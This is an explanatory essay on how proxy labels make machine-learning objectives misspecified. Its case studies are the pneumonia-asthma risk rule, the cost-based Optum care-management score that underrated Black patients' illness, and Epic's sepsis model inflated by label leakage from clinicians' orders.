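# How domain experts catch misspecified objectives that model developers miss

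## How an objective can be wrong while every test looks right

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. Its developers choose a quantity for it to predict, maximise or minimise, called its *objective*, and a training procedure adjusts the model until it does well on that quantity. Developers can seldom write down everything they want, so they use a *proxy*, something they can count, such as re-arrest in place of reoffending, or time spent on a site in place of satisfaction with it. An objective is *misspecified* if a model can meet it without fulfilling the purpose behind it.

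Some misspecified objectives are easy to spot early. For example, a simulated robot that exploits a bug in its simulator to climb a wall looks absurd to anyone watching. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) worry more about the ones that "do not make themselves known in test settings" and surface only after long or large-scale use.

### The label and the intended outcome

Most predictive models learn from *labels*, the recorded answers for past cases: this patient died, that borrower repaid. The *intended outcome* is what the people using the model want it to track, whether or not anybody recorded it. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, write Y for the label and Y* for the intended outcome. Let X be the information the model receives about a case, and let ℓ be a loss, a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. The developer picks the function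 f that minimises the average loss against the label:

E[ ℓ( f(X), Y ) ]

What the developer wants is a low value of something else:

E[ ℓ( f(X), Y* ) ]

Developers test a model on cases held back from training. Those cases carry the same kind of label as the training data, so the score estimates how well the model predicts the label, rather than the outcome the label stands in for. If two settings had identical inputs and labels but different outcomes, the model would get the same test score in both, though it could be useful in one and dangerous in the other. A bigger test set would not reveal the difference, because it would still score the model against the label.

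If the loss is the squared error, the damage has an exact form. The best possible f is then E[Y | X], the average label among cases that look alike to the model. Its expected loss against the intended outcome is

E[ Var(Y* | X) ] + E[ ( E[Y* | X] − E[Y | X] )² ]

No model that uses only X can remove the first term. The second term is the gap between the label and the intended outcome. More data and larger networks do not change it, because they only bring f closer to E[Y | X].

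Guerdan and colleagues call the systematic difference between Y and Y* *target variable bias* and trace it to five sources. The label may measure the intended outcome badly (outcome measurement error). Past decisions may have changed the outcome (intervention effects), determined whose outcomes were recorded (selective labels), or favoured some kinds of people over others (selection bias). Something missing from the data may also have influenced both the decision and the outcome (confounding). They divide model-building into a measurement step, which is choosing the recorded data that will stand for Y*, and a prediction step. Held-out tests check only the prediction step. Developers often use whatever label is already in the database, without noticing that this is a measurement choice. Guerdan and colleagues found that 66 of 72 experiments on people making decisions with the help of predictive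 models used set-ups in which the proxy and the intended outcome were the same.

### Pneumonia, asthma and the risk of death

The standard example comes from the mid-1990s, when clinicians and machine-learning researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to make pneumonia care cheaper by finding patients who could safely stay at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes their data, which covered 14,199 adults with pneumonia, all inpatients, at 78 American hospitals, with 9,847 used for training and 4,352 for testing. A company had compiled the records mainly to work out hospital death rates adjusted for how ill the patients were.

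The label recorded whether the patient died in hospital within 60 days, but the intended outcome was whether the patient would be safe at home. Cooper and colleagues stated the assumption connecting the two, which was that a patient with a very low chance of dying under hospital treatment would also have a very low chance of dying at home.

The models did well when scored against the label. The team compared eight methods, and when each picked out roughly the safest 30% of test patients, fewer than 1.5% of those patients died. For the safest tenth, about 435 people, seven of the eight methods made at most two mistakes. These scores were accurate. The findings on admission do predict who dies in hospital, but those predictions include the effect of the treatment each patient went on to receive.

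*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) reports that the clinicians rejected plain accuracy as the measure because it counts sending a dying patient home as no worse than admitting a healthy one. They wanted a death rate of no more than about 1% among the patients the model called low risk. The most accurate set of rules was right in 90% of cases, but it called nearly everyone low risk, and almost 10% of those patients died. When the developers weighted a missed death thirty times as heavily as a needless admission, accuracy fell to 45% and the death rate in the low-risk group fell to 1%. The clinicians' knowledge had improved the objective, but the new measure still used the old label. A false "low risk" meant a patient who was admitted and died in the hospital, so if hospital care saved a patient who would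 have died at home, calling that patient low risk counted as correct.

Ambrosino and colleagues saw the general problem. They wrote that any model trained on these records had actually learned "low risk for inpatient mortality", and they named their categories accordingly. But nobody had yet listed the patients for whom the difference mattered.

According to Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), who revisited the project two decades later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a program that learns if-then rules had learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than others. Caruana (2017), one of the developers, recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the developers themselves noticed the rule was odd, which took no medical training, although the story is often retold as one of doctors catching a mistake.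 When the developers raised the rule at the next project meeting, the doctors said the pattern was probably true. They regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so they hospitalised such patients at once, sometimes straight into intensive care. People with asthma also watch their breathing and seek help early. All this care pushed their death rate below average. Sending these patients home because a model predicted a low risk of death would take away the treatment that had lowered their risk.

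In *The outcome of community-acquired pneumonia in patients with chronic lung disease*, Dusemund, Chronis and colleagues (2014) found the same pattern in Swiss hospital records from 2002 to 2010, where 1.4% of 2,700 pneumonia inpatients with asthma died, against 4.8% of matched patients without chronic lung disease. They called the reason "not obvious". Their possible explanations included earlier care, more watchful doctors, a greater readiness to admit milder cases, and the anti-inflammatory effect of inhaled steroids. They had no data on intensive care. They doubted that early attention was the answer, because patients with heart failure, who might also be expected to seek help early, died more often than their controls. The explanation matters because steroids might still protect a patient who is sent home, but intensive care would not. The doctors' account is plausible, and although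 the hospital records cannot settle whether it is right, it was a good reason not to act on the rule.

### Why a readable model mattered

The project's most accurate model was a neural network, whose many adjustable numbers, called weights, are tuned together in training. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor. On one dataset the network's AUROC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard formula that adds up weighted factors. On the 14,199 patients the advantage was only about 0.02. The network described by Cooper and colleagues had about 600 weights, and none of them means "asthma lowers risk", a relationship that appeared as a single line in the rule learner's output.

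The team assumed that the network had picked up the asthma pattern too. According to Caruana and colleagues, they could have fixed that, for instance by retraining without the asthma patients, but they set the network aside because they could not tell what else needed fixing. Perhaps pregnant women had also received aggressive care and looked safe. The team went with logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern as well, but a person could find the weight and change it.

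The 2015 work bears the worry out, at least in part. Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the old data, one that adds up a separate curve for each factor and for a few pairs of factors:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Anyone can plot and inspect each of the model's curves. The model reached an AUROC of 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843, so making it readable did not reduce its accuracy here. It showed the asthma effect again, along with lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the 1990s team had not recognised. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause and recommend further investigation.

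Repairing such a term also takes knowledge from outside the data. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests having a domain expert set the asthma term to zero. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes an edit that gives asthma patients average risk and calls it conservative, because their risk should arguably be higher than average. There may not be a single right value, since Y* depends on how the model is used rather than on the data. For example, Caruana points out that an insurer setting money aside for future care would do better to leave the asthma effect in.

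### Coding errors, weak models and noisy labels

A misspecified objective is easy to confuse with more ordinary faults, such as coding errors. If a programmer had accidentally swapped "yes" and "no" in the asthma column, the rule learner might have printed the same rule. The program would not have been computing what its developers intended, and correcting the error would have made the strange result disappear. In the pneumonia project, however, the code worked as intended, and the doctors' first contribution was to tell the developers that the pattern was probably real.

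A weak model, by contrast, predicts its own label badly, which shows in its test score. More data or a better method may help a weak model, but neither would have helped here. Cooper and colleagues found that the network's error fell little beyond about 3,000 training cases. The Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues take from earlier work on child-welfare screening, distinguishes a weak model from a wrong target. It involves imagining that the model predicts the label perfectly and considering what problems would remain. A perfect forecast of death in hospital would still rate many asthma patients as safe, so the problem is the target.

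Labels can also be noisy, particularly when people assign them by judgement. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats each such label as a true value plus error, and divides the error into the difficulty of the item, the labeller's lasting habits, and temporary causes such as fatigue. Asking more people to label each item can average out some of this error, but it doesn't help when the label accurately records the wrong thing. That can happen even with whether a patient left the hospital alive, which is about as clean a label as medicine offers.

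### Three ways to see the gap

A test score depends only on X and Y, so seeing the gap requires other information. The pneumonia case suggests three ways to get it.

The most direct approach is to measure Y* separately. For pneumonia, this would ideally mean assigning patients at random to home or hospital, which Cooper and colleagues ruled out as unethical. They proposed instead to give the model's advice to a random subset of doctors, then compare how the patients fared and how many stayed at home. They also planned to use a related study that had followed both outpatients and inpatients. When Y* cannot be measured, Guerdan and colleagues recommend checking the predictions against several other outcomes that experts consider reasonable. For example, researchers could test a health-care algorithm trained on the cost of care against records of illness. This approach produces numbers, which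 are hard to dispute, but someone must first decide which outcome is worth measuring. It is also slow, and several proxies may share the same flaw.

Reading what the model learned takes less work and covers every patient at once, but it requires a model that people can read and a reader who knows what to expect. It also gets harder as the model grows. Caruana and colleagues built a second model to predict hospital readmission. It had more than 4,000 terms, and they did not try to go through them all.

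They instead used the remaining method, which is to examine individual cases. One patient had a 93% predicted chance of returning to the hospital within 30 days, and the six factors that contributed most to the prediction were all drugs from the last stay, several of them for chemotherapy. A clinician can recognize from that list a cancer that is not responding to treatment, and can judge whether the prediction makes sense. The same check works on a model that nobody can interpret. A lung specialist who sees the chart of an asthma patient with pneumonia next to the advice to send the patient home will probably object, even without having heard of the rule. However, reviewers see only the cases that somebody picks, and one surprising case does not show that a predicted probability is wrong.

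### Who counts as a domain expert

A *domain expert* here is someone whose knowledge comes from working or living in the field where people use the model. This includes trained practitioners such as doctors, and front-line staff with or without a professional title. Guerdan and colleagues note that social workers screening reports of child abuse weigh what callers tell them by phone, none of which reaches the model, and that these workers have raised concerns about the scores they receive. Domain experts also include members of the community that the model affects. Chew and colleagues observe that when labellers disagree on questions such as what counts as hate speech, the disagreement often reflects real differences in meaning, and a developer who does not share the labellers' background may mistake a correct reading for an error. Even in the pneumonia case, a patient with asthma could have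 supplied part of the explanation, which is that people with asthma learn to seek help early.

These people all know how the records came about, including who received which treatment and what never got written down. But they may not use that knowledge even when they are on the team. In the pneumonia project, clinical experts selected the 46 patient characteristics in the data, including asthma, and clinicians set the 1% limit on deaths. Yet according to Caruana, the doctors did not explain the danger for asthma patients until a developer showed them the rule.

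## Health spending used as a stand-in for illness

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary-care appointments and help coordinating treatment. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to rank patients and select the few who should get this care. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

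In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of these products while it was in use. They did not name it, but New York regulators and the press soon identified it as Impact Pro, made by Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group.

### The programme and its score

A health system wants to find the patients whom the programme would help most. It can't observe this directly, because no patient can be seen both with and without the extra care. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The software's developers then made a second substitution and used next year's medical spending to measure need, so the label was spending instead of the intended outcome, illness that the programme could help to manage.

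Spending was an attractive choice because it efficiently summarizes a person's health needs, appears in many datasets and requires no cleaning, Obermeyer told Scientific American (*Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*). The model predicted spending from the previous year's insurance claims, which list age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. The developers deliberately excluded race from the inputs.

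The team studied a large academic hospital. Its health system ran the score three times a year, Obermeyer later told the Commonwealth Fund, a health-policy foundation. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. For other patients above the 55th, the health system sent their primary-care doctors background from medical records and claims, and asked whether the patient would benefit. The main sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015, all insured.

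### Equal costs, unequal illness

The team compared each score with two things: what the patient cost in the following year, and how ill the patient was. A score is *calibrated* across two groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to:

E[ outcome | score, Black ] = E[ outcome | score, White ]

Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have nearly the same costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. A developer who looked for racial bias by comparing predictions with the label, which was cost, would have found hardly any.

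The score was a poor measure of illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. These counts include only conditions a doctor has diagnosed, but laboratory results and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at a given score. They had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes, poorer kidney function, more severe anaemia and higher cholesterol. Based on earlier research on blood sugar and survival, the difference in diabetes severity alone would correspond to a 30% difference in the death rate.

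The explanation is that Black patients receive less care than equally sick white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. When Obermeyer and colleagues also held the particular illnesses constant, the gap was $1,144. Black patients had lower bills for surgery and specialists, and higher ones for emergency visits and dialysis. Lack of insurance cannot explain the gap, because everyone in the sample was insured. The paper discusses practical obstacles that come with poverty, such as transport, work and child care, as well as discrimination and distrust between patients and doctors. It cites a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when they were randomly assigned a Black doctor.

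The study cannot show how much each of these contributes, but its argument requires only that equally ill patients generate unequal bills, because an accurate forecast of bills will then rank them unequally. A shortage of treatment made Black patients look healthy, whereas in the pneumonia records intensive treatment had made asthma patients look safe.

To measure the gap's effect on the programme, the team simulated a ranking without it. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the study's best-known result, and it measures the size of the disparity. Better software would probably not achieve the whole change, because the simulation relied on how many conditions patients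 turned out to have, which can't be known in advance.

### Changing only the label

To test more fairly what software could achieve, the team trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the label. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up in the year. The team then looked at the top 3% of patients under each model, using the one-third of the data they had kept out of training.

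| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models look fairly similar on the usual measures, and each predicts the other two outcomes reasonably well. But the Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

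Total cost was a poor label even for a health system that cared only about its budget, provided it had thought about which costs the programme could change. Care management saves money mostly by preventing crises that end in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost is therefore the more relevant column in the table. The illness model predicts avoidable cost almost as well as the total-cost model does, and the model trained on avoidable cost beats the total-cost model on both avoidable cost and illness.

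Obermeyer and colleagues use the term *label-choice bias* for the gap between a prediction of the label and an ideal prediction of the intended outcome. Choosing a better label still takes judgement. A plain count of chronic conditions gives mild hypertension the same weight as heart failure, and it misses undiagnosed conditions. The researchers do not claim to have found the correct label, and they describe health as having no single precise measure.

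### Who found it, and what they had

Obermeyer is a doctor and researcher. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, testimony to the US Senate, Obermeyer (2024) traced this work on AI to practising emergency medicine. Sendhil Mullainathan, the senior author, studies computation and behaviour at the University of Chicago's business school, and the journal published the paper under economics. Brian Powers and Christine Vogeli worked at Boston hospitals. Together, the four knew how patients come to receive care, what an insurance claim records, and how to test a prediction.

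In an interview that PBS republished, Mullainathan explained that people talked a great deal about algorithmic bias but knew little about the algorithms already in wide use, because outsiders rarely get to examine them. The team started from that lack of knowledge, not from a strange case or a doctor's complaint. According to Massive Science's *Is artificial intelligence worsening COVID-19's toll on Black Americans?* (2020), Obermeyer was at a health system that had bought the software, and the health system let the team use both the software and the patient data for research free of charge. The team had no contact with the manufacturer until it had finished the study, took no money from the manufacturer and signed no confidentiality agreement.

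The hospital's data consisted of the model's inputs, scores and objective, and the patients' later health and costs. With claims and scores alone, the team might have confirmed only that the model predicted cost well. Adding the health records revealed the disparity but not its cause. Because the team also knew the objective, they could identify the label as the likely cause and test that idea by replacing the label.

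Access is only part of the answer. When the team approached the manufacturer, the company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients in its own national dataset and found the same pattern, so it evidently had data that could reveal the problem. Researchers had also known for at least two decades that Black patients receive less care at the same level of need, but nobody had connected that fact to the choice of label and checked its effect. Obermeyer also criticized medical researchers, telling the reporter whose article Massive Science republished that software developers, hospitals, insurers and researchers had all been thinking about the problem in a way that was "subtly but importantly wrong".

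### Actuaries measured accuracy in dollars

Actuaries, who estimate financial risk for insurers, had already examined these products closely. Their American professional body, the Society of Actuaries, had been commissioning comparisons of risk-scoring tools since the 1990s. In the latest of these, *Accuracy of Claims-Based Risk Scoring Models*, Hileman and Steele (2016) tested 42 models, including versions of Impact Pro, on the claims of a million people.

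Hileman and Steele warned against relying on R², the share of the variation in spending that a model explains, because a few extreme patients can distort it. They added several other measures and urged users to choose the one that fitted their business problem. But all of their measures compared predictions with spending, and they left out models that predicted anything else, such as the risk of a hospital stay, as beyond the study's scope.

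One of the measures, the *predictive ratio*, was designed to find bias against particular kinds of people. It divides a group's average risk score by its average actual cost, after scaling both to the whole population, so a value of 100% means the model is right on average for that group. The actuaries calculated it by medical condition, age and sex, cost range, generosity of insurance, and region, but not by race. They would probably have found little bias if they had, since the 2019 study showed that the score was close to calibrated for cost in both racial groups.

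The Society stated that it endorsed none of the software, and judging the scores by how well they predicted spending was not simply a mistake. Much of the demand for such scores came from *risk adjustment*, in which insurers with healthier customers pay insurers with sicker ones, and expected spending is the right measure for that purpose. The problem arose when people used the same standard to choose patients for extra care. Vendors had a reason to keep drawing attention to the standard. The consulting firm Milliman (2016), for example, announced in a press release that its software had topped the competition in the actuaries' study.

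### Doctors with discretion changed little

When a patient scored below the software's automatic cut-off, the hospital's doctors could weigh what they knew about the patient in making the decision. One might expect them to notice when a very ill person had a middling score.

The team therefore compared actual enrolment with several simulated alternatives. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled as many patients from each score band as it did, but at random, the figure would have been 18.3%. The team credits doctors with correcting a small part of the bias, but the reported p-value for the difference is 0.83, so it could be due to chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted illness in each band would have raised the Black share to 26.9%. Enrolling those with the most predicted illness regardless of their original score would have raised it to 29.2%.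 Better choices within the bands could thus have achieved about four-fifths of the gain from a new ranking.

In the same comparison, the people who actually enrolled had 3.3% of all the active chronic conditions in the sample. Random picks within the score bands would have captured 3.4%, and picks based on illness 6.4%. By this measure, the hospital's software and clinical judgement together were no better at finding sick patients than the software combined with random selection.

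That does not show that the doctors judged badly, because enrolment also depended on which practice a patient attended, whether the patient lived in a nursing home and whether insurance coverage was continuous. Doctors may also have looked for patients who seemed likely to take part, or had other reasons that a count of illnesses would not capture. Still, they did little to make up for the score's flaws, so a health system could not have relied on them to do so. A doctor reviewing one patient at a time also could not see the pattern across thousands.

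### Optum's defence and the repair

Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019) quotes Optum calling the study's conclusion "misleading" and pointing out that cost is only one of many data elements in the product. In a statement carried by Healthcare Finance News, the company said the research had confirmed that the model was highly predictive of cost. Optum also said such tools should never replace a doctor's expertise, according to PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*.

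The claim about cost was correct and was one of the paper's own findings. The argument from doctors' expertise is weaker because the doctors at this hospital changed the outcome very little.

By 2020 the company's position had hardened. A spokesman told the reporter that the study "grossly mischaracterized" a cost predictor based on one health system's incorrect use of it. If so, the fault would lie with the customer and not the objective. Obermeyer agreed that the model was unbiased as a predictor of cost but disagreed that only one health system had misused it, since "everyone was very obviously using it to predict risk". Hileman and Steele's 2016 description of Impact Pro, which drew on background material from the vendor, supports Obermeyer. It lists the design of "effective care and case management strategies" among the product's uses. The product had other outputs besides the cost score,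 so a customer could have used it more carefully, but choosing patients for care management was not an unusual use.

New York regulators reacted almost at once. On 25 October 2019, two state officials wrote to UnitedHealth objecting to the use of past spending to sort current patients, according to MLex's *New York officials decry Optum healthcare allocation algorithm as biased* (2019). Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reports that they told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it.

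The manufacturer had already been working privately with the researchers on a repair. In its national data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores. The researchers suggested keeping the inputs and the training process but replacing the label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Some improvement was to be expected, because the new label included a measure of health and the test counted illnesses. Blood tests would have provided a more independent check. The repair required no new statistical method, but Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that the hard part, producing a better label, takes a "deep understanding of the domain". They continued the work unpaid, aiming to include the improvements in a future version.

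Chicago Booth's *Holding Algorithmic Bias at Bay* describes an initiative that grew out of the study, founded in November 2019 to help health organisations examine their own algorithms. In its free playbook, the initiative advises them to list every algorithm they use, screen each for bias, retrain or suspend any that fail, and set up a permanent system for preventing bias.

### Later tests of the explanation

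A cost label may not always produce this result, according to a study by Milliman, which had an interest in the answer because its own models predict cost. In *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, Rode and Leida (2020) compared 135,247 Black patients in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, with the same number of White patients of similar ages. In the top 3% of scores from one of the two models, the Black patients had 21.5 chronic conditions on average and the White patients 21.7. Rode and Leida suggest that their models avoid the bias because they leave out each patient's past costs and make little use of past procedures, which may reflect income as much as illness.

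Their figures allow another explanation. Black and White patients in this sample had almost the same number of recorded conditions, 9.4 and 9.3, but the Black patients cost more, at $978 a month against $915. This is the reverse of the spending gap that drove the 2019 result, so a cost label might have done little harm whatever inputs the model used. Rode and Leida also had no laboratory results, and they acknowledge that undiagnosed illnesses would not appear in their data. The test does show that the harm from a cost label depends on the population, so each health system has good reason to check for it among its own patients.

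*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that leaving out an input can improve predictions of the intended outcome when the label differs systematically from that outcome. Developers commonly give a model all the data they have because they assume useless information does no harm. Under a linearity condition, adding an input Z to a model that already uses the information X makes predictions of the intended outcome worse if, among people with the same X, Z rises with the label and falls with the intended outcome (or the reverse).

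Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with arrests as a proxy for crime. If two people have the same arrest record, the one who lives in a more heavily policed area is more likely to be arrested again but has probably committed fewer offences, because offences there more often lead to arrest. Adding the neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its forecast of arrests and worsens its forecast of crime. They also apply the argument to data from the care-management study, comparing a model that uses all the available inputs with a more selective one. Developers can seldom check whether the condition holds, because they rarely have data on the intended outcome, so they need someone who can explain how the label came about.

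Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, try to automate part of this work. Their metric estimates how much data a small network needs to learn about each group of patients under a given label. If the groups differ greatly, the label may mean something different for each. They calculated the metric on 1,024 patients for the same three labels the 2019 team used. Among high-risk patients, the gap between Black and White patients was 0.47 on a logarithmic scale for total cost and statistically indistinguishable from zero for chronic conditions. A warning that needs so few records would be easy to obtain. But the metric can only compare labels that someone has already proposed, and here its developers knew the right answer beforehand.

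### Cost labels in 2025 and 2026

The criticism is now standard, but it is unclear how far practice has changed. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) still lists the use of cost as a proxy for need among the recurrent failures of health data science. It illustrates these failures with published cases but gives no figures on how many health systems rank patients this way today. At least one of Optum's competitors, Arcadia, responded to the 2019 study by telling customers that its own score does not rely solely on cost. It is also unclear whether Optum ever sold a version with the combined index.

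Models that predict spending will remain because they have legitimate uses. Rode and Leida mention payments between insurers under the Affordable Care Act and setting rates for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. An organisation that already has such a score for its finances can easily reuse it to choose patients, and the score's accuracy figures would not show that this is a mistake.

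## Sepsis alarms and X-ray readers that learned from traces of treatment

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals. Antibiotics and intravenous fluids work best when given early, and Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research linking each hour of delay to a 4% rise in mortality. A model that warned doctors before they would otherwise notice could save lives. Hospital records contain the vital signs and test results that such a model needs, but they also contain the doctors' reactions to the illness, and a model can learn to predict sepsis from those instead.

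### A disease with several starting times

Early sepsis has vague symptoms. Tom Valley, an intensive care doctor, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that it can be hard to know which patients with an infection can go home with antibiotics and which might need intensive care. Even afterwards, researchers have to use a rule to decide who had sepsis and when it began. Three rules are common in the United States, and Dutta and colleagues applied all three to the same 198,494 encounters (hospital stays and emergency visits) at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-based health system.

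| Definition | Main use | What sets the starting time | Encounters with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | A culture or antibiotics | 5,832 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality to Medicare | Signs of body-wide inflammation plus organ dysfunction | 2,366 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | A culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction | 3,881 |

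More than twice as many cases met the Sepsis-3 definition as met SEP-1. The median time from arrival to onset was 1.7 hours under the surveillance definition and 5.8 hours under SEP-1, so a warning three hours after arrival could come after onset under the surveillance definition but before onset under SEP-1.

### The first Epic model and the Michigan test

Epic Systems makes the record-keeping software that more than half of American hospitals use. The company released its first sepsis model in 2018, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The model was a logistic regression that computed a score from 0 to 100 from a patient's record and updated the score every 15 to 20 minutes. Epic developed and tested it on 405,000 patient encounters, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

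Epic labelled a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Karandeep Singh, a doctor and researcher at the University of Michigan, criticised both choices in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Billing codes are a poor guide to who was ill because hospitals and departments bill differently. The onset time was a deeper problem, because hospitals want an alarm to catch sepsis that their staff have not yet recognised. Singh explained that clinicians miss cases, and that Epic had in effect trained the model to predict the ones they noticed, at the moment they noticed them.

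In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Singh's team tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's medical centre. They replaced the billing label with federal surveillance criteria, combined with diagnosis codes that counted only when clinical signs supported them. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

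If the hospital had acted on scores of 6 or more, a threshold within the range Epic recommends, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) and still missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). About 12% of the alerts were right, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had promptly given antibiotics to most of the correctly flagged patients. Only 183 had not received them promptly, or about one for every 38 alerts.

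Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that should come before real use. It said their low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to screen broadly, while doctors and nurses on the ward would need a higher one. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

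The last point is fair, since the alarm is meant for those patients, although hospitals would have to decide whether finding them was worth nearly 7,000 alerts. The threshold is a weaker defence. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but it could not have caught more than the 33% of cases that the low one caught. It would also have left the AUROC unchanged, because the AUROC measures how well the model ranks patients, whatever threshold a hospital sets.

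Singh conceded that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but said the two sides differed over how to define the onset and timing of sepsis. Optum had likewise defended an accurate forecast of cost. Epic's figures could be correct for its own label, but a hospital could learn little from them about how much warning it would get.

### How a doctor's suspicion reached the score

Even the Michigan test may have overstated the model's performance. It used scores from before each patient met the criteria for sepsis, but doctors often act before then. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at two o'clock and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. The model used antibiotics as an input, so its score rises. At three o'clock, new test results show that the patient meets the criteria for sepsis. A researcher who counts every score before three o'clock would credit the model with an early warning, though the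 doctor had acted first.

This is *label leakage*, in which a model's inputs already contain the answer or a strong hint of it. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured its effect using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. The team included computer scientists as well as Singh and Valley. They used four kinds of order as signs that a clinician suspected sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and tests for lactate, which can build up in the blood during sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria.

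The team then re-evaluated the model three times, moving the cut-off earlier each time. They took the highest score before the cut-off for each hospitalisation and again counted a score of 6 or more as an alert.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged (sensitivity) | Share of alerts that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
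| Before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

These columns are easy to confuse. The university's news release said the model could "correctly identify a high-risk patient 87% of the time", but 0.87 is the AUROC, which measures only how well the model ranks patients. Using the same scores, the model flagged 79% of sepsis cases, and only 16% of its alerts were right.

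In the last row, the AUROC is slightly worse than guessing. The precision of 5% is about the same as the share of all hospitalisations that involved sepsis, so staff learned almost nothing about a patient's risk from an alert at that stage.

The AUROC fell to 0.53 when the team counted only scores from before a blood culture was ordered, but it was 0.61 for scores from before fluids were ordered, almost as high as with no such restriction. Doctors may order a blood culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, so this pattern fits the leakage explanation.

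Another possible reason for the drop is that the record contains less information early in a stay, when any model would do worse. The median sepsis patient had 22 clinical orders on file at the first sign of treatment and 79 when the criteria were met. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second cut-off and the third, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. More than half of Epic's drop might therefore have occurred without any leakage from orders, so removing the antibiotics input might not have been enough to repair the model. The cause matters less to a hospital deciding whether to use the alarm, because the model gave no useful warning before doctors acted.

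Other researchers reached a similar conclusion by measuring the delay. They said the model appeared to predict sepsis "long after the clinician has recognized possible sepsis" (quoted in *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, Becker's Hospital Review). According to EHRIntelligence, clinicians first acted a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score crossed the higher thresholds.

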